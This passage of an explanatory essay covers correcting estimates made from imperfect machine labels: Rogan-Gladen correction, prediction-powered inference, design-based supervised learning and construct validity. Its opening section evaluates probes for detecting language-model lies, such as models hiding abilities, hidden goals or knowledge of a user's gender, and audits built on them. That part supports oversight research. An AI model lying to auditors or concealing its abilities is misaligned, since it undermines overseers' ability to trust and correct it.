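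The figure of 0.797 is too high as a forecast, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on that dataset, and with 16 candidates some will do well by luck. To test for this, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the basic one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8.

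So specialising can help somewhat if an organisation knows what it is looking for. A company worried that a model is concealing its abilities can write instructions about concealment and test the probe on such cases. When Cooney and colleagues trained the instruction-pair probe on more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues' project, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Lies became easier to detect in some models and harder to detect in others.

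Even a very good probe needs support from other evidence when lies are rare. Suppose a model makes 10,000 denials and 100 of them are lies. A probe that catches 94% of lies and flags 3% of honest denials will flag 94 lies and 297 honest denials, so about three-quarters of the flagged denials will be honest. The probe would still save an investigator a lot of work, because checking 391 denials instead of 10,000 would find nearly all of the lies.

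Cooney and colleagues judged that the lie detectors they tested were far from able to support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". They contrast this with a more modest goal, which is to use detectors as one of several tools in an audit. A detector can be useful there even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying, as long as someone investigates what it flags.

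Evidence used to check a probe should have different weaknesses from the probe. A second probe trained on the same instruction pairs may share the first one's mistakes. A judge that reads the model's reasoning may miss a lie that doesn't appear there, but a probe might catch it. The model's actions can be more informative than either. If a model denies knowing a user's gender and then uses the feminine "contente" for that user in a French translation, the translation is evidence against the denial that doesn't depend on any probe.

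## Can imperfect labels still support sound conclusions?

Labels that are too inaccurate for decisions about individual cases can still support an estimate about a group. In the example of 10,000 denials, most of the 391 that the lie probe flagged were honest, so a flag is weak evidence that a particular denial is a lie. But an investigator may only want to know what share of the denials are lies, and can calculate the correct figure, 1%, from the number of flags and the probe's two error rates.

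An accurate estimate for a group doesn't show that the individual labels are accurate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended items were in a catalogue. Compared with human labels, it made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives on about 200 items. These errors partly cancelled out, so its overall rate was only 4 percentage points too low, although 12% of its labels were wrong.

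### Correcting an observed rate

A classifier's positive labels are a mixture of true cases that it detects and other cases that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Prevalence is the share of cases that really have the property. Collecting the terms that contain it gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence + (1 − specificity)

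and therefore

true prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 9.5% of a clinic's 10,000 patients as having a disease. The corrected prevalence is 0.045 / 0.85, or 5.3%.

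| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 476 | 474 | 950 |
| Not flagged | 53 | 8,997 | 9,050 |
| Total | 529 | 9,471 | 10,000 |

Only about half of the flagged patients have the disease. That share depends heavily on the disease's prevalence, or base rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 95% of flagged patients would have the disease if half of all patients did, but only 15% would if 1% of all patients did.

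### Error rates from somewhere else

The clinic may have taken the 95% specificity from a published study. Suppose the specificity at this clinic is 91%, perhaps because more of its patients have a harmless condition that resembles the disease. The corrected prevalence is then 0.005 / 0.81, or 0.6%. About 62 patients have the disease instead of 529, and only 6% of the flags are right.

A four-point change matters this much because most patients are healthy. If the classifier flags 9% of healthy patients, they account for almost all of the 950 flags. Such a change is quite plausible. For example, the melanoma classifier ADAE wrongly flagged large harmless lesions much more often than small ones, so its specificity would fall at a clinic that saw more large moles.

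The clinic therefore has to measure the error rates on a large enough sample of its own patients. If it tests 100 healthy patients and the classifier correctly classifies 95 of them, the 95% interval for specificity runs from roughly 91% to 99%. The corrected prevalence could be anywhere from 0.6% to 9.6%, even before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity.

Small samples have caused problems in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue of films was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and estimated a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% from a larger sample of 164 pairs. The specificity estimate still depended on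 three mistakes among 94 pairs. The paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%, and it included the uncertainty about both error rates in its intervals. It also had to assume that the error rates were constant across 65,704 pairs.

The correction is also unreliable when the classifier is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the formula becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

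*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that flagged nothing in one batch of an automated agent's conversations. The formula can't produce an estimate above zero from zero flags. The paper calls a near-zero rate uninformative, which is a little too strong if the sensitivity is known, because with a sensitivity of 20%, no flags in 300 independent cases would suggest a true rate below about 5%. But the paper's judge caught roughly 20% of the *types* of failure, and the formula needs the share of individual failures caught.

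When no trusted labels exist for a new setting, a researcher has to assume that some measure of the classifier's accuracy carries over from the old one. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) describes two such assumptions. Under *measurement stability*, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Under *outcome stability*, the share of cases that have the property stays the same among flagged cases and among unflagged ones.

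An estimate of a clinic's disease prevalence can depend on which figures from a published study are assumed to carry over. Suppose the study had a prevalence of 20%, and the classifier had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In that study, 82% of flagged patients and 2.6% of unflagged patients had the disease. If those shares carry over to a clinic where the classifier flags 9.5% of patients, the clinic's prevalence is 10.1%. If sensitivity and specificity carry over instead, it is 5.3%.

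Dell and Rambachan consider measurement stability plausible when the property physically produces the signal, as when burning crops produce smoke that a satellite detects. A change of sensor could still violate it. Outcome stability may suit a score built to forecast the outcome, such as a poverty score based on phone records. For a disease that changes how tissue looks, measurement stability seems the better starting assumption, but it fails if a new clinic sees different kinds of healthy patients.

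### Errors that create, hide or reverse an association

Researchers often want to know how a property varies with something else, such as whether one group's posts are more often toxic. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the difference measured from the labels equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a true difference of 10 percentage points is measured as 8.5.

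Errors that differ between the groups can distort conclusions much more. Suppose sensitivity is 90% in both groups, but specificity is 95% for group A and 85% for group B, perhaps because group B's dialect leads to more false positives.

| Effect on the comparison | True rate, A | True rate, B | Labelled rate, A | Labelled rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a difference | 10% | 10% | 13.5% | 22.5% |
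| Hides a difference | 20% | 10% | 22.0% | 22.5% |
| Reverses a difference | 15% | 10% | 17.8% | 22.5% |

In the first row, with groups of equal size, the classifier labels 90% of posts correctly. But a regression of the label on group membership would show a 9-point gap where none exists, and adding more posts would make that gap more statistically significant.

The label may instead be the explanatory variable. In the clinic's table, 50.1% of flagged patients and 0.6% of unflagged patients have the disease. If the disease adds $1,000 to a patient's costs and the classifier's errors are otherwise unrelated to cost, flagged patients will cost about $496 more on average than unflagged ones. A regression of cost on the label would therefore estimate roughly half the disease's actual effect.

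Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Adding a random sample of trusted labels

A researcher can have experts label a random sample of the same cases instead of assuming error rates. The experts' labels alone would give an unbiased but imprecise estimate of how the experts would label the whole set. Adding the machine labels can make the estimate more precise.

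Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this by subtracting the machine's average error. Let *ŷ* be the machine label and *y* the trusted one, with *n* cases that have both and *N* others that have only *ŷ*. The estimate of the average of *y* is

(average of *ŷ* over the *N* cases) − (average of *ŷ* − *y* over the *n* cases)

and its 95% interval extends on either side by

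1.96 × √(variance of (*ŷ* − *y*) / *n* + variance of *ŷ* / *N*)

The method allows for any kind of bias in the classifier, but both sets of cases must come from the same population, and the classifier must not have been trained on either set.

Suppose a hospital group has machine labels for 100,000 patients, 9.5% of them positive, and doctors examine another 1,000 chosen at random. The classifier flags 95 of the 1,000, and the doctors find the disease in 48 of those 95 and in 5 of the other 905. The classifier's rate in the sample is 9.5% and the doctors' is 5.3%, a difference of 4.2 points. Subtracting that difference from the 9.5% rate among the 100,000 gives an estimated disease rate of 5.3%.

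The margin of error is about 1.4 points, no better than with the doctors' 1,000 labels alone. The classifier's false alarms add as much noise as its correct labels remove. A later version of the method gives the machine labels a weight, *λ*:

(average of *y* over the *n* cases) + *λ* × (machine rate in the large set − machine rate in the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original estimate, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. The best weight here is about 0.5, which cuts the margin to about 1.05 points, the same precision the group would get from about 1,700 examinations.

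Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on datasets in which every case had a trusted label. They hid most of the labels and counted how many labels they needed to reject a hypothesis, such as the hypothesis that at most 20% of galaxies have spiral arms.

| Subject | Trusted labels needed with machine labels | Trusted labels needed without |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 316 | 799 |
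| Spiral galaxies | 189 | 449 |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 |
| Gene expression | 764 | 900 |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |

The saving ranges from about 15% to 60%. In each application, an interval that treated the machine's predictions as correct missed the true value.

### Correcting a regression

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, produces a corrected value for each document that a researcher can use as the outcome in a regression. A model first predicts the trusted label from the machine label and other information about the document. Call its prediction *g*. Let *r* be 1 if experts coded the document and 0 otherwise, and let *s* be the probability that the researcher would choose the document for coding. The corrected value is

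*g* + (*r* / *s*) × (*y* − *g*)

Suppose experts code one document in ten at random. Ten documents have *g* = 0.8, but their trusted label would be 0. The nine that experts don't code keep the value 0.8, and the one they code gets 0.8 + 10 × (0 − 0.8) = −7.2. The ten values average exactly 0. In a real sample they would average 0 only over many repetitions, but that is enough to remove the bias. A value of −7.2 does not show whether that document has the property, so the method is useful for averages and regressions but not for decisions about single documents.

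The researcher must know *s* for every document, and it must never be zero. People often break the second condition by coding only texts that contain certain keywords. As Dell and Rambachan point out, a language model's errors probably vary with the words in a text, so its errors on posts that mention "inflation" may be a poor guide to its errors on the rest. Researchers can oversample likely posts as long as the others keep a known, nonzero chance of selection. Egami and colleagues split the documents into groups and compute *g* for each group with a model trained on the others, so that no model is fitted to the same labels it will correct.

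They tested the method on a simpler task, estimating how common each category was, using 17 sets of texts with 100 trusted labels each. The table shows three of the sets, each with about 500 texts. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true rate, and typical error is in percentage points.

| Category | Accuracy of machine labels | Coverage, machine labels only | Coverage, corrected | Typical error, trusted labels only | Typical error, corrected |
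|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 67.2% | 94.0% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The corrected intervals worked even when the machine labels were poor, but poor labels added almost no precision. In a regression on bills in the US Congress, the method reduced the typical error by 14% compared with using the trusted labels alone, and by 31% when the language model was given five worked examples.

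### The choice of model and prompt

Without the correction, a researcher's result may depend on the choice of model and prompt. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan labelled congressional bills and financial headlines with different models and prompts in *Large Language Models* (2024). Dell and Rambachan report that the resulting estimates differed in size, statistical significance and sign.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on a larger scale, using 18 language models to produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, once with the human labels and again with each set of machine labels.

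Conclusions based on model labels differed from those based on human labels for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and about half with the smallest, compared with 53% for labels assigned at random. On average across tasks, GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that human labels did show and reversed the direction of another 4%. Higher accuracy made these errors less likely but did not rule them out.

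Baumann and colleagues wrote the hypotheses themselves, and about half compare texts with and without some keyword, so these figures don't mean that 31% of published findings are wrong. The researchers also treat a result that just misses significance with human labels as evidence of no difference. Disagreements were most common near the significance threshold, though they also occurred far from it. The models are from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may do better.

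Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68.3% of those with a difference, at least one combination significantly reversed it. Each task had at least 90 combinations, so if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, a search through all of them would find at least one 99% of the time. The labels were not independent, but the calculation shows that the 94.4% mostly measures the danger of trying many combinations and reporting one. The same calculation does not account for the reversals, or for the 26% from GPT-4o alone.

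Correction removes much of this arbitrariness. Two researchers who use different models but the same trusted sample are estimating the same quantity, and using the worse model mainly makes the estimate less precise. Baumann and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false positives, but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and machine labels. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because the uncorrected analysis treats thousands of doubtful labels as certain.

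Their more surprising result is that 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions, on average, than any method that also used machine labels. In theory, adding machine labels with the best weight should not make an estimate less precise when samples are large. Errors in fitting the correction to a small sample may explain the result. A researcher with 1,000 trusted labels should at least compare the corrected interval with the one from those labels alone.

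### When the trusted label is wrong

All of these corrections aim at the trusted label. On average, the prediction-powered estimate equals

E[*ŷ*] − (E[*ŷ*] − E[*y*]) = E[*y*]

so the machine's bias cancels whatever it is. The target property *z* does not appear. If *y* is a hospital bill and the researcher wants to know about health, the method will give an accurate estimate of average spending.

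Suppose 10% of comments are toxic, but the trusted coders call 14% toxic because they mistake friendly swearing for abuse. The correction moves the machine's estimate to 14%. This improves an estimate of 20% but worsens one of 11%, and the interval narrows around 14% as the coders label more comments. If friendly swearing is more common in one group, the coders' mistake will also create a difference between groups in a corrected regression.

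Even random mistakes by human coders matter when the label is yes or no. If 5% of cases are positive and the coders mislabel 5% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, they will label 9.5% of cases positive, because there are many more negatives to mislabel. An estimate corrected with their labels will then be centered on 9.5% instead of 5%.

Egami and colleagues list the accuracy of the trusted labels as a limitation. Dell and Rambachan use "ground truth" to mean only the careful application of a chosen definition, and warn that trusted labels can't correct arbitrary errors in machine labels if they contain arbitrary errors themselves. Baumann and colleagues avoided the problem by removing texts on which annotators disagreed. Their results therefore provide little evidence about disputed texts, where the choice of trusted label matters most.

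### Choosing what to measure when measures are cheap

Language models also make it easy to try different definitions. Economists have measured uncertainty about economic policy by counting newspaper articles that contain certain words. A researcher could now ask a model to apply a dozen written definitions to the same articles in an afternoon, then keep the one that gives the most interesting result. A trusted sample can correct the labels under each definition without establishing which definition is right.

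Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, a lecture for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, propose a way to limit this choice. It builds on Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a network of predictions. The researcher lists the candidate measures and states how a good measure should behave. For example, a measure might have to correlate at 0.4 or more with one quantity and at no more than 0.2 with another, and differ by some minimum amount between two groups. The researcher then discards the measures that fail, repeats the main analysis with each remaining one, and reports the range of results.

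Suppose five measures of policy uncertainty give estimated effects on hiring of −6%, −4%, −1%, 0% and +3%. If the first and last miss the thresholds for inclusion, the reported range is −4% to 0%. But if a slightly looser threshold would have admitted the last one, the range would be −4% to +3%, and the direction of the effect would be in doubt. A researcher could therefore get a preferred result by choosing among thresholds instead of measures. Dell and Rambachan recommend basing the thresholds on earlier evidence and publishing by how much each measure passes or fails. Fixing the thresholds before seeing the effects on hiring would also help.

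The calculation must also allow for sampling error, both in the effects and in which measures pass. The range covers only the listed measures. If all five depend on journalists using the word "uncertainty", they may all miss a period when firms worried about policy but newspapers wrote about something else.
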